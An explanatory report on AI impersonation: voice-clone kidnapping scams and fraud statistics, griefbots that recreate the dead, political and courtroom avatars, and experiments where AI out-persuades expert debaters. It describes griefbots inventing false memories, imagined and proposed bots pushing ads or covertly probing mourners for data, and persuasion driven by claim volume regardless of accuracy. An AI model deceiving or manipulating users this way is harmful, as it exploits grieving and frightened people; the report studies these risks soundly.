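Deborah Del Mastro, of Martinez, received a call from a local number, according to Fox News' *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare* (2026). In *The Worst Day of My Life*, her written testimony to the US Senate, Del Mastro (2026) says a man told her he had her daughter and asked whether the daughter had panic attacks. Del Mastro then heard a woman crying, panicking and telling her mother she was sorry, and took the voice to be her daughter's ("IT WAS HER VOICE").

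The man told Del Mastro that her daughter had witnessed a drug deal and that his boss, a Mexican cartel leader, wanted $20,000. He warned that if they lost touch, she wouldn't see her daughter again. Del Mastro drove to a Walmart and sent $2,000 to Mexico, then sent $500 from another shop. After she locked her keys in the car, her husband picked her up and sent another $1,700. About four hours into the call, she heard the voice again, saying "I'm so sorry Mom, I love you". A second, harsher man then came on the line. The callers demanded another $2,000 but settled for the $1,200 the couple had left, bringing the total to $5,400. The caller then said he had released her daughter outside a Walmart. Del Mastro couldn't find her there, so she phoned her and learned that she was at work.

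Del Mastro's account leaves little doubt that criminals staged a kidnapping and that she believed she was hearing her daughter. The claim that they cloned the daughter's voice is an inference. Del Mastro never mentions AI in her testimony, but *The AI Deception Machine* (2026), the Senate Special Committee on Aging's web page for the hearing, listed her as a "Victim of AI-Enabled Scam".

News outlets and databases differed in how certain they were that AI had cloned the daughter's voice. Leib (2026) expressed doubt in the headline, *Woman loses thousands to scammer using suspected AI to mimic daughter's voice*, and the AI Incident Database's *Deborah Del Mastro* (2026) used "reportedly". NBC Palm Springs (2026) stated as fact that the scammers had cloned a snippet of the daughter's voice, "likely from a public social media post". The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Fake Kidnapping Scam Leads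 to Financial Loss* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, described the scam as a clear case of harm from an AI system. Software wrote that entry, which carries a notice that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

A cloned voice is plausible because current systems need only a few seconds of audio and Del Mastro recognised the voice twice. But an accomplice could also have done the crying. Sobbing hides much of what makes a voice distinctive, and she heard the voice only briefly each time. After the question about panic attacks, she also knew what to expect, which would have excused anything odd in the sound, much as the story about an ill researcher did in Wenger and colleagues' Zoom experiment. She mentioned no recording of the call in her testimony, and nobody can test the voice without one. Arshad (2026) reported in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake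 a kidnapping* that police in Martinez were still investigating in October.

Whatever the voice was, the scam also depended on keeping the couple on the line. The threat about losing touch delayed a call to the daughter for five and a half hours, and that call ended the scam at once. Del Mastro doesn't say whether the husband, who sent $2,900 of the $5,400, ever heard the voice.

Similar accounts predate cheap voice cloning. Schildhorn (2023), a Philadelphia lawyer, described a February 2020 call that used what he took to be his son's voice in *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, given at a hearing on scammers' use of AI. Voice-cloning software existed in early 2020, but it was harder to use and generally needed more audio. The caller may have used an unusually early clone, or Schildhorn may have been frightened enough to mistake a stranger's voice for his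 son's.

### What the FBI counts

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) publishes yearly totals of the complaints it receives from the public. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives 1,008,597 complaints and losses of $20.9 billion for 2025. Of these complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. People aged 60 and over reported $352 million of that.

The figure for "distress" scams, the FBI's name for family-emergency scams, is just over $5 million. As a share of the reported AI-related losses, that is

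$5 million / $893 million ≈ 0.0056

or about 0.6%. The FBI's wording leaves open whether the $5 million covers only complaints that mention AI. If it covers every distress scam, the share involving AI is smaller still.

Most of the $893 million comes from investment fraud, where criminals use AI to write messages or to fake endorsements from celebrities and chief executives. News summaries can obscure this. For example, *New FBI Report*, from AARP, the American organisation for older people, gives that total and names "family in distress" calls as its first example. The table shows selected categories from the FBI's breakdown, with averages calculated from its totals.

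| Type of crime | Complaints mentioning AI | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | $145,100 |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | $224,100 |
| Confidence and romance, including grandparent scams | 626 | $19.0 million | $30,400 |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | $27,200 |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | $1,700 |

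Distress scams could account for a larger share of victims than of money lost. The average investment complaint adds about as much to total losses as 27 cases like the Del Mastros'. The FBI gives no count of distress complaints. If the $5 million covers only AI-related cases, there can be at most 626 of them, because the FBI puts grandparent scams under confidence and romance fraud and gives each complaint a single crime type. The average loss would then be at least $8,000.

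Each complaint gets only one crime type, so similar calls can also end up in different rows. An analyst could reasonably file the Del Mastro case under extortion, because the callers threatened violence. The rows add up to only 13,496 complaints and $799 million in losses, so the breakdown omits about 8,900 other complaints that mention AI, with $95 million in losses.

The FBI defines "AI Related" as meaning that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". A complaint about a fake trading platform advertised as using AI could therefore qualify even if the criminals used none. If a grandmother paid a scammer who had cloned her grandson's voice, and she didn't suspect the voice was fake, her case would not be counted unless someone else added a reference to AI. The FBI notes on its pages for individual states that the label is for tracking purposes only.

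### The same scam without a clone

The FBI's comparisons with earlier years include no AI figures from before 2025, so they can't be used to measure the growth of AI-related fraud. Complaints about confidence and romance fraud, the category that contains grandparent scams, offer indirect evidence. Among people aged 60 and over, these complaints rose by 34% between 2024 and 2025, from 7,626 to 10,188, and losses rose by 50%, from $389 million to $584 million. That age group's complaints of all kinds rose slightly faster, by 37%, as did its total losses, by 59%. Because the category also includes romance fraud, calls from people posing as grandchildren could have risen unusually fast without this showing in its totals.

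Data from the FTC, which collects reports about consumer fraud more generally, show a similar pattern. Reported losses to impostor scams were $2.6 billion in 2022, $2.95 billion in 2024 and $3.5 billion in 2025. Total reported fraud losses rose faster, from about $8.8 billion in 2022 to $12.5 billion in 2024 and $15.9 billion in 2025. Impostor scams fell from about 30% of the total to 24% and then 22%, largely because losses to fake investments grew quickly.

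These totals are a poor measure of family-emergency fraud. People lost nearly $1 billion of the $3.5 billion to scammers posing as businesses and about $920 million to scammers posing as government agencies. The FTC's announcement has no separate figure for scammers posing as relatives. The FTC's data also overlap with the FBI's, so adding the two would count some victims twice. Neither set of figures shows the surge one would expect if voice cloning had transformed impostor fraud as a whole, but the data support no stronger conclusion.

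Scammers had been posing as relatives successfully without copying their voices. McAfee's *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023), a report from a company that sells security software, cites figures for the "Hi Mum" scam, in which a text message claims to come from the victim's child. People in the UK reported losing £1.5 million to the WhatsApp version in four months of 2022. Victims in Australia lost an average of $5,742 that year, presumably in Australian dollars. That average is comparable to the Del Mastros' loss, even though these victims were only reading a text from a stranger. McAfee concedes that a near-perfect copy of a voice may not be necessary.

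The report then quotes "testimonials of those who have experienced an AI voice scam". These are reader comments on an FTC article about the subject, and none of those quoted mentions AI. One man had received two calls from someone who begged him not to tell his grandma. He asked when the caller had last spoken to her, and the caller said two weeks ago, although she had been dead for years. The caller evidently knew very little about the family, which fits a generic script better than a carefully prepared voice clone.

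### Missing reports and mistaken ones

Most scam victims never appear in federal data. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), produced with an industry coalition called the Stop Scams Alliance, surveyed a representative sample of 5,173 American adults. Six percent said that a scammer had tricked them out of money in 2025, which implies about 15 million victims and losses of about $68 billion. Only 13% of the scams described to Gallup reached the FTC or federal law enforcement, and the share rose to only 20% for losses of $2,000 or more.

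Family-emergency calls probably account for a small share of scam losses, even after adjusting for under-reporting. In Gallup's survey, victims reported 7% of scams to federal law enforcement. If victims reported distress scams to the FBI at the same rate, and the unreported ones were just as costly, the true loss would be $5 million divided by 0.07, or about $71 million, which is about 0.1% of Gallup's $68 billion. This estimate could be far too low if families are especially reluctant to report these scams, or if the FBI counts many of them in other categories.

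It is harder to estimate how many of the calls used AI, because some victims of a voice clone never suspect one, while others blame AI for a voice that belonged to an accomplice. In the survey experiment by Heiding and colleagues, listeners recognised human scam callers as human less than half the time. Victims who learn that the call was a hoax also have a reason to attribute the convincing voice to a clone, since that is less embarrassing than having mistaken a stranger for their own child.

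A simple equation shows how much these errors matter. Let p be the true share of scams that use AI, s the chance that a victim of such a scam says so, and f the chance that a victim of an ordinary scam wrongly says so. The share of victims who report AI is then

m = ps + (1 − p)f

Gallup found that victims reported AI or a deepfake in 12% of scams, and warned that victims may find AI hard to detect. If only a quarter of victims of AI scams notice the AI and no other victims wrongly suspect it, the 12% figure implies a true share of 48%. If 60% notice it and 10% of other victims wrongly suspect it, the same figure implies a true share of 4%. No one has measured how often real scam victims notice AI or wrongly suspect it.

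Only 2.2% of IC3 complaints mention AI, a much lower share than Gallup found. This is partly because Gallup asked people directly whether the scam had involved AI, whereas the FBI counts only complaints that mention it. The two also cover different events, since IC3 takes complaints about data breaches and harassment as well as scams.

Police rarely have better information than the victim. An ordinary phone call leaves a record of the number and duration but no audio. In the Del Mastro case, the money went to Mexico within minutes. To confirm that a voice was synthetic, investigators would need a recording that a laboratory could test, or the caller's computer and files.

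### One in four adults

The best-known statistic about these scams, that one in four adults has experienced one, comes from McAfee's report. In April 2023, a market research company emailed people in seven countries an invitation to an online questionnaire, and 7,054 completed it, about 1,000 in each country. When asked "Have you or someone you know experienced an AI Voice Scam?", 10% said it had happened to them and 15% said it had happened to someone they knew.

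The 25% is therefore not the share of people whom a scammer has called. Many people can answer yes because of the same widely told incident, and respondents weren't asked how anyone knew that the voice was artificial. The average also weights each country equally, regardless of population. In India, 47% said yes, compared with 8% in Japan.

The share of respondents who received such a call also doesn't fit well with the share who know someone who did. Suppose that 10% of people had received one and that each respondent has five friends or relatives who would mention it. Among respondents who hadn't received a call themselves, 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, would then know someone who had. In the survey, only about 17% did. Victims may keep quiet, and cases may cluster within families, but many of the 10% may also have been describing ordinary scam calls.

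McAfee also reported that 77% of victims lost money. Entrepreneur wrote instead that 77% of people who received such a call lost money, a far higher rate than any script achieved in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues. In the United States, 14% of McAfee's respondents said they had experienced a voice-clone scam. If 77% of them lost money, nearly 11% of American adults had lost money to voice clones by April 2023, compared with Gallup's figure of 6% for all scams in 2025.

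A newer version of the claim comes from *State of the Call 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 12,000 consumers in six countries by Hiya, which sells protection against unwanted calls. One in four Americans surveyed said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past year. Another 24% said they wouldn't be able to tell, according to CXM's *AI Turned Phone Fraud into an Arms Race the Carriers Are Losing*. The perception tests suggest that many of those who said yes couldn't tell either. Hiya's figure also includes calls impersonating banks and companies, not just relatives. Digital IT News' *Truecaller Report* says the caller-identification company Truecaller got 30% with a question that grouped family members with celebrities and politicians.

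Such figures often change meaning as others repeat them. *Deepfake phone calls*, from the British consumer organisation Which?, cites an earlier Hiya survey in which a quarter of UK consumers said they had received a deepfake call. Its headline instead gives a quarter as the share of UK scam calls powered by AI. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Voice Scams Target 1 in 4 Americans* (2026), another machine-written entry in the same monitor, records Hiya's later survey itself as an AI incident.

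The British numbers also imply an implausible amount of money. According to Which?, two in five of those who received a deepfake call fell for it, a third lost money, and the average loss was £13,342. Taking the third to mean a third of those who fell for it, the average loss per UK adult is

0.25 × 0.4 × 1/3 × £13,342 ≈ £445

in a single year, from deepfake calls alone. Gallup's estimate for all scams in the United States works out at about $270 per adult. The other reading, that a third of everyone who received a call lost money, makes the British total larger still.

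### Bosses and officials

The largest well-known case of deepfake impersonation involved colleagues instead of relatives. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong at Arup, a British engineering firm, paid out HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) after a video call with what seemed to be the company's chief financial officer and other staff. Arshad recounts that the worker had at first suspected phishing but dropped his doubts because the others on the call looked and sounded like people he knew. Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake.

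That one payment was about five times the FBI's figure for all distress scams in 2025. Few families could send as much money as an employee can send from a company's accounts, and in this case the copied colleagues made one another more believable. The case is therefore better evidence that a staged meeting can overcome suspicion than that a familiar face alone can. The FBI's $30.3 million figure for AI-related business email compromise also includes emails written with chatbots, so it doesn't show how much involved copied voices or faces.

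Scammers can usually impersonate officials without imitating a specific person. People reported losing $798 million to government impersonation in 2025, less than 1% of it in complaints that mention AI. One woman told Gallup that after she posted online about two missing cats, she got a call from the "Sheriff's department". The caller transferred her to a supposed emergency vet, who charged her about $780 for surgery. She presumably didn't know how anyone at the sheriff's department should sound, so the caller only needed to sound confident.

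Some scammers impersonate specific officials. In October 2026, police said that scammers had used AI to clone a sheriff's voice (Cole, 2026, *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*). The FBI warned in May 2025 that someone was impersonating senior US officials in a malicious messaging campaign, and that December it warned that the campaign was continuing. Public figures' voices are easier to clone than those of private people because hours of their clean speech are available online. A cloned voice would probably help a scammer most when the target knows the official's voice, as a deputy or government colleague would.

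## Chatbots and videos that recreate the dead

Fraud statistics don't cover griefbots, which are chatbots that imitate dead people. Their users choose to talk to them, know that they are software and often supply the memories they draw on. Evidence about how griefbots influence users comes mostly from descriptions by the companies that make them and from interviews with a few dozen mourners. Other recreations of the dead are presented to judges, voters and television audiences, who didn't ask for them.

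### What the services sell

The services differ most in whether the dead person ever said the words attributed to them. HereAfter AI recorded its customers while they were alive. Its app prompted them for stories about their childhoods, relationships and experiences, according to an older HereAfter FAQ page. A grandchild could later ask for an early memory and hear the grandparent's recording of one. Customers paid monthly or made a larger one-time payment, and the relatives they invited listened for free.

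A service like this might play an unsuitable recording, but it can't make up an opinion for the grandparent about something that happened after they died. Project December can, because users describe a person and a language model writes new replies in that person's manner. Jason Rohrer, a video game designer, announced it as his "vacation project" in a September forum post, *Project December is out now* (2020). An account cost $5 at first. For Scientific American's *Can Digital Ghosts Help Us Heal?* (2025), a reporter used it to recreate a father who had died 12 years earlier. The reporter supplied about a dozen of the father's emails and letters and a 100-word description.

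Séance AI, from the software company AE Studio, also writes new text in the style of a dead person. Customers enter the person's age and cause of death, score personality traits from 1 to 5 and paste in writing samples. AE Studio's *Seance AI* describes a product meant for short sessions that bring closure. The company switched from a monthly subscription to charging per session because it didn't want to make repeated use easy. But Fortune (2024) reported that basic sessions were free and extras such as a recreated voice cost $10, so the pricing did little to discourage people content with text from returning.

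You, Only Virtual has the opposite aim, promising customers, in a line quoted by Undark, that they will "never have to say goodbye". Families can begin building its copies, called Versonas, while the person is alive. *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* describes a boy named Jayce who talks to a "Robo-Dad" while his parents upload speeches for graduations and weddings they may not be there for. When Jayce said he wanted to cheat on an assignment, the AI voice told him he was a smart cookie who didn't need to. That answer is persuasion in a father's name, in words generated by a language model, even if most parents would approve of it.

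| Service | Source of the words | When people make the copy | Payment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HereAfter AI | The person's own recordings | Before death | Monthly or single payment | Shutting down |
| Project December | New text | After death | Upfront fee | Listed as available |
| Séance AI | New text, with a recreated voice as an extra | After death | Free sessions, paid extras | Listed as available |
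| You, Only Virtual | New text and speech | Before death, in Jayce's family | Free and paid use | Active in early 2026 |

HereAfter's undated closing notice, *It's time for us to say goodbye*, tells account holders to email the company for their recordings. On the older page, the company had promised customers a chance to download them if it ever failed. A 2026 press release from the University of Colorado Boulder still lists HereAfter as a working service, so lists of griefbot companies need checking. The evidence that the other services still operate is better, though not conclusive. Rohrer's website lists Project December among his current work, and AE Studio's page says Séance AI is open to the public.

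Carla Sofka, a professor of social work at Siena College in New York, told Undark that mourners who want to stop using a griefbot might have to face a second death. They could also face one if the company running the bot closes. HereAfter's customers can keep real recordings, but people whose bots generated their answers would have only a transcript of things the dead person never said.

Many mourners don't use these companies. Of the 26 people in China whom Li and Lan interviewed, 17 had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, sometimes alongside other programs. Scientific American mentions others who have used ChatGPT, Gemini or companion apps such as Replika. With a general chatbot, no designer decides how long a conversation with a simulated dead person should last.

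### Sixteen mourners and two kinds of ghost

Manning and colleagues, at Colorado, studied whether it matters if the software speaks as the dead person or about them. The version they call "reincarnation" wrote in the first person, as in "I love tulips". The version they call "representation" described the person's tastes and habits from outside, as a family archivist might. Each of the 16 participants typed to both versions over Zoom, in random order, for about 20 minutes each, and then compared them in an interview.

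A researcher, whom participants met at the start, screened every reply, so each took 60 to 90 seconds to arrive. The team had expected to edit heavily but changed little and seldom regenerated a reply. Participants therefore read nearly unedited GPT-4 output, but the researcher could block a cruel or bizarre answer, a safeguard that a mourner alone with a chatbot doesn't have.

The participants were aged 22 to 50, and ten chose a grandparent. Only two had lost the person within the past year, and two had lost theirs more than 20 years before. The study therefore provides little evidence about the first months of grief.

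Participants accepted much of the program's output. One woman said that the first-person version gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Another woman's grandmother had promised, when she was a child, to visit her after dying. She thanked the program for keeping the promise and asked it to come again. A third received a message asking whether she was taking care of her own heart as well as everyone else's, and wondered how the program had come up with it. She took the question as personal, though it would suit almost anyone who looks after other people.

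When a reply was wrong, participants often worked around it. Some took a break or changed the subject, and one overlooked Spanish endearments that her grandmother, who only said "mija", would not have used. Participants found errors of manner harder to forgive than errors of fact. The man whose simulated stepfather wrongly greeted him as "champ" nearly abandoned the session, according to CU Boulder's *If you could chat with an AI ghost*. Another participant found the replies too long and dry, more like emails than texts.

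Participants' tolerance for factual errors matters for persuasion. They often asked about things they had forgotten or had never known about the dead person. GPT-4 had to invent many of the answers, and nobody in the conversation could check them. Participants could check the tone, but a language model can get the tone right while getting the facts wrong.

The third-person version did little to keep people at a distance. Several began calling it "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it had introduced itself as speaking about that person. One man asked it, as if it were his grandfather, whether he was on the right path in life. It described what his grandfather would have said, and he answered, "That sounds like him." Nobody treated the first-person version as a narrator. A service probably couldn't rely on third-person wording to remind users what they were talking to.

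The university's press release says that participants preferred the first-person version across the board, but the paper reports more mixed reactions. One woman preferred the third-person version because it "felt less like impersonating". Another found the third-person version more like her grandmother, who used to talk at her instead of with her. One man reported only one emotional moment, which he had with the third-person version.

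All 16 participants said they would use the technology again, according to the press release, but almost all worried about what it would do to grieving relatives. One woman feared that her brother would become addicted to asking an AI ghost for an explanation that would never satisfy him. Communication researchers have long found that people expect the media to influence others more than themselves, so the participants' confidence that they could resist the technology's influence isn't strong evidence that they could.

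### Invented memories

A single supervised session can't show what happens over months. Li and Lan's interviewees had used griefbots for a median of about six and a half months, and they described changes in how they remembered the dead.

Some memories grew stronger. A 19-year-old said her vague recollections of her grandmother had deepened as she talked with the chatbot. Li and Lan explain that the software builds its replies from facts users typed in, so users keep revisiting those memories but not the ones they left out. Since people tend to leave out unpleasant memories, they gradually come to remember the dead person more favorably. One woman said she would slowly forget her father's stubborn and stern side, because she didn't want him to become like that.

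The program can also add details to a user's memories. A 29-year-old woman showed an old photograph to an AI version of her grandmother. The program replied that the day had been windy and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf, wrapping it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman didn't remember this and couldn't tell whether she had forgotten it or the software had made it up. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) connects her story with a November 2026 paper by the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward, who calls the general problem "mnemonic distortion".

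Rebecca Nolan, a Canadian, had a similar experience but reacted differently. Her father died when she was 14, and 15 years later she began training a bot on recordings he had made. *AI ghosts are a 'tool of our age.'* (Beauchemin, 2026) reports that the bot described her and her father putting up a tent on a camping trip. Nolan was sure this had never happened. She got angry and told the bot to stick to its data. She now wishes she had never made it, because she used to hold imaginary conversations with her father and feels that he has since "been removed outside of me".

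The two cases suggest that mourners are more likely to form a false memory when they have no clear memory that contradicts it. People forget much of their childhood, and anyone might forget a scarf on a windy day. Li and Lan cite earlier research in which people came to remember events that never happened, but their own interviewee had only become unsure. Nobody has measured how often griefbot users come to believe an invented event.

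### The case for comfort

According to the theory of continuing bonds, keeping up a relationship with the dead is a normal part of grief and can help people find meaning in a loss. Psychologists who study bereavement no longer assume that mourners have to let go. Robert Neimeyer, a therapist at the University of Memphis, sometimes asks a patient to imagine the dead person sitting beside them, healed of any pain they had in life and ready to talk. A griefbot could make the exercise more vivid.

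A Scientific American reporter used Project December to simulate a dead father and asked him why he had always been so selfish. The program replied that he had grown up fighting for his share, and that "It's hard to unlearn things that kept you alive." The reporter thought this was a fair point and came away with more sympathy for him, persuaded by an argument that the software generated in a dead man's name. The change was probably for the good, but nobody can know whether the real father would have offered that excuse.

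In 2023 Anna Xygkou of the University of Kent, with Neimeyer and others, published interviews with ten people who had used chatbots while grieving. The interviewees rated the bots more highly than even close friends, who often seemed to want them to recover faster than they could. They also seemed more able to socialise normally, because they no longer worried about being a burden. Xygkou's team had expected them to withdraw from other people.

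Undark reported that only five of the ten people had talked to a simulation of the person they had lost, while the rest had used characters in other roles, such as a friend. Most had stopped within a year and described the bot as something for the first, most intense stage of grief. Xygkou's summary was that the bots "worked for these 10 people".

Mary-Frances O'Connor, a clinical psychologist at the University of Arizona, is more worried about that first stage. She describes grieving as slowly learning that someone is gone while the brain still treats the relationship as permanent. In one study, about a third of newly bereaved people felt that the dead person had contacted them. A program that answers in that person's voice could confirm the feeling just when it is hardest to question. Neimeyer worries about the 7 to 10% of bereaved people who are constantly insecure in their relationships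 and could become hooked on such a program.

The sociologist Sherry Turkle objects to any external relationship with the dead. SevenPonds' *Will AI “Deadbots” Change How We Grieve?* quotes her view that "in holding on, we can't make them part of ourselves". Nolan's complaint about her father fits this closely and the reporter's experience doesn't, but each is only one person's account.

The three interview studies cover 52 people, of whom 47 had talked to a likeness of someone who had died. Most had chosen to try the technology or had volunteered to. Manning and colleagues accepted only people willing to talk to an AI version of the dead person. Li and Lan recruited from social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning, and they required at least a month of use, which excluded anyone who had tried a griefbot, hated it and soon stopped. Xygkou's team struggled to find even ten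 users. Beauchemin reports a survey in which most Canadians said they wouldn't use a griefbot after losing a partner, so the interviewees are probably more favourable than mourners in general.

Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark, who have begun a study of griefbots that will include how common they are, say there is still little empirical evidence about their effects. There is hardly any on whether they persuade people. Manning and colleagues asked people how the conversations felt, as did Li and Lan, but neither group measured influence, and published accounts of the 2023 interviews mention no measure of it. To measure influence, researchers would have to record people's beliefs or choices before and after they talked to a griefbot, and compare the results with those from an ordinary chatbot giving the same advice.

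### Influence on people who know it is software

Amy Kurzweil, a cartoonist who worked with her father on a chatbot of her grandfather, and the philosopher Daniel Story argue that a griefbot can move mourners without deluding them. People cry over characters in novels while knowing they don't exist, and griefbot users can respond in the same way. The 2023 interviews support this point, since nobody in them was confused about what they were talking to. Joshua Barbeau, who recreated his fiancée Jessica with Project December eight years after her death, said he knew it wasn't really her. "But your emotions are not an intellectual thing," he added, as NDTV reported.

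Knowing that the grandmother is software protects a mourner from believing that she is alive or speaking from beyond the grave, but the mourner's other beliefs can still be influenced. The man who asked a simulation of his grandfather about his path in life wanted to know what his grandfather would have said. A person can know they are talking to a simulation and still treat its answers as good evidence of that. The quality of the evidence depends on how closely the simulation matches the person, and digital twins have so far matched real people only weakly.

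The comparison with novels also leaves out who controls the text. A novelist finishes the book before anyone reads it, and every reader gets the same one. A griefbot company can rewrite the program's instructions at any time, and the program can fit each reply to what the mourner has just said. O'Connor gives the example of a ghost that asks the user not to end the conversation. That request would not falsely claim that the ghost is human, but it could still keep a lonely person online, and paying, for another hour.

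This influence may not be strong. In the experiments by Kuch and colleagues, a known person's cloned voice did little to increase trust in an obviously artificial character. Weisbuch and colleagues found that people discount a feeling of familiarity when something reminds them of its source. But those participants weren't grieving and hadn't asked for the copy. A mourner has often written the copy's personality, corrected its mistakes and made excuses for it, all of which would tend to make the mourner discount its familiarity less.

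### Hidden advertising, imagined and proposed

The best-known examples of a griefbot manipulating its users are fictional. Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, at the University of Cambridge, used a method called design fiction, inventing three companies to show what careless design could lead to. They made a website for one of the companies, and Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?* explains that the company isn't real.

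In the first story, a company called MaNana lets an adult grandchild recreate a grandmother who never agreed to it. The grandchild finds the bot comforting until the premium trial ends and it starts recommending food delivery services in the grandmother's voice and style. The grandchild feels that this insults her memory and wants to retire the bot with some dignity, but the company has no procedure for that.

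The second company, Paren't, serves a dying woman who leaves a bot for her eight-year-old son. The bot helps at first, but as it adapts to the boy, it begins to say that they will soon meet in person. This could mislead a child that age about death, even if an adult has told him that the voice is a program. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend age limits for this reason.

The third story is about unwanted messages. An older parent secretly buys a twenty-year subscription from a company called Stay, as a gift to the family. After the parent dies, one adult child ignores the bot and receives a barrage of emails in the parent's voice. The other talks to it, becomes exhausted and feels guilty about what will happen to it. Neither can suspend it without breaking the contract their parent signed.

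Companies have also expressed interest in advertising, though in milder forms than in the MaNana story. Alex Quinn runs the parent company of StoryFile, which makes interactive video avatars. He told NPR's *AI 'deadbots' are persuasive* (2025) that he wouldn't want his own grandmother to say anything inauthentic, and that scripted endorsements would put customers off. But he was "absolutely interested" in other ways of making the bots suit advertisers, such as putting a commercial break between parts of a conversation or having the avatar ask about, for example, the user's favourite athlete and which jerseys might appeal. "We can instruct those avatars to actually probe for information," he said.

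A mourner can recognise an advertisement that interrupts the conversation. The questions about jerseys would be harder to spot, because a dead father who asks about football seems to be taking an interest. The mourner might never connect the chat with an advertisement that appears elsewhere a week later.

You, Only Virtual was thinking of showing non-paying users a short advertisement before they could talk to their Versona, according to SevenPonds's summary of a February 2026 article in The Atlantic. The company's founder, Justin Harrison, was also considering having the bots drop targeted advertisements into the conversation, which is very close to the scenario the Cambridge researchers had invented.

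Neither man said that his company had done any of this. Quinn did say that companies were already testing AI avatars internally, but he meant interactive endorsements by living celebrities. None of these accounts includes a documented case of a griefbot selling something in a dead relative's voice. James Hutson, a researcher at Lindenwood University in Missouri, expects one eventually. He points out that audiences long ago got used to dead celebrities in commercials, and that they have also got used to advertisements on streaming services they pay for. In 1997, a decade after his death, a digitally altered Fred Astaire appeared in a commercial for Dirt Devil vacuum cleaners. However, viewers knew that was an advertisement, and they weren't related to Astaire.

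### Courtrooms, interviews and elections

Public recreations reach people who didn't choose to talk to the dead, and are usually openly meant to persuade. Christopher Pelkey died in a road-rage shooting in Arizona. In May 2025, more than three years later, a video avatar of him addressed the judge at the sentencing of the man who shot him. His sister, Stacey Wales, made the avatar with her husband and a business partner, using tools from their work creating digital twins of corporate clients.

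Pelkey had no chance to consent, and the words weren't his. Wales told Scientific American that she didn't trust generative AI with the script, so she wrote it herself and had the avatar forgive the gunman. She said this was what her brother would have said, since he was more forgiving than she was. She hadn't warned the rest of the family and worried about how they would react. Her mother was confused at first but now loves to rewatch the video.

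Judge Todd Lang knew the video was AI-generated. He said "I loved that AI" and "I feel that that was genuine", then imposed the maximum sentence. It is unclear whether the video influenced his decision. The avatar had offered forgiveness, which would ordinarily be a reason for leniency. The video might have made Pelkey more vivid to the judge and his death seem worse, or it might equally have had no effect on the sentence.

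The case also didn't test the effect of a familiar voice, since the judge presumably hadn't known Pelkey, though the relatives in the courtroom had. But the avatar did make Wales's text sound like Pelkey himself forgiving his killer in the first person. If Wales had read it aloud, the judge would have heard a sister's opinion of what her brother would have felt.

Joaquin Oliver died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. His parents, who campaign for tougher gun laws, had an AI avatar of him made, and in 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed it. His father, Manuel Oliver, called it "just another advocacy tool". The family consented on Joaquin's behalf. His death was the reason for the interview, so an attentive viewer would hardly have thought he was alive. Viewers would have had more trouble telling which opinions were his, which were his parents' and which came from the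 software. NPR's report on the interview gives no evidence that it changed anyone's view of gun laws.

Voters often know a dead politician's voice well. In January 2024, a book launch in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu featured an AI-made video of M. Karunanidhi, who had led the state's governing party, the DMK, until his death in 2018. It showed him praising the leadership of his son M. K. Stalin, the party's leader and then the state's chief minister. The same month, Erwin Aksa, a senior figure in Indonesia's Golkar party, posted a video in which former president Suharto, who died in 2008, urged people to vote for the party's candidates. Aksa said in the post that the video was made with AI.

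Suharto and Karunanidhi both died before such videos were practical, so neither could have given informed consent. The DMK had the backing of Karunanidhi's son, but the video praised him. It is less clear whether anyone in Suharto's family approved. Most adults in either place would have known that the speaker was dead, but people who received a copy without the caption could have mistaken it for an old recording.

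Golkar's share of the parliamentary vote rose from about 12% in 2019 to about 15% in February 2024. The video could have contributed, but so could the party's candidates, its spending and its support for Prabowo Subianto, who won the presidential election on the same day.

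## What more capable models could add, and how to test for it

Many of the copies described so far relied on fixed recordings, prepared scripts or language models that developers have since replaced. A stronger model could make an impersonation more persuasive by arguing better, holding a live conversation, or imitating a person's style and memories more closely. It could also hold many more conversations at once. The evidence is strongest for better arguing, because researchers have tested AI directly against expert human persuaders.

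### Better arguments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or AI persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

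The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points compared with the control group. Members of the public shifted it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their own conversations. After this coaching, they shifted opinion by 9.7 points, still 4.1 points less than the AI.

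The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it wrote. It answered almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

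The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did (R² = 0.75), and people were hardly more likely to feel that a partner had lied when more of the partner's claims were false (r = 0.05).

An impersonator would struggle to use the advantage of fast, detailed replies. If a grandson answered a text within a second with 300 words of facts, he wouldn't sound like himself. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI that replied more slowly and briefly seemed more human to the people it talked to, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, but was 4.2 points less persuasive.

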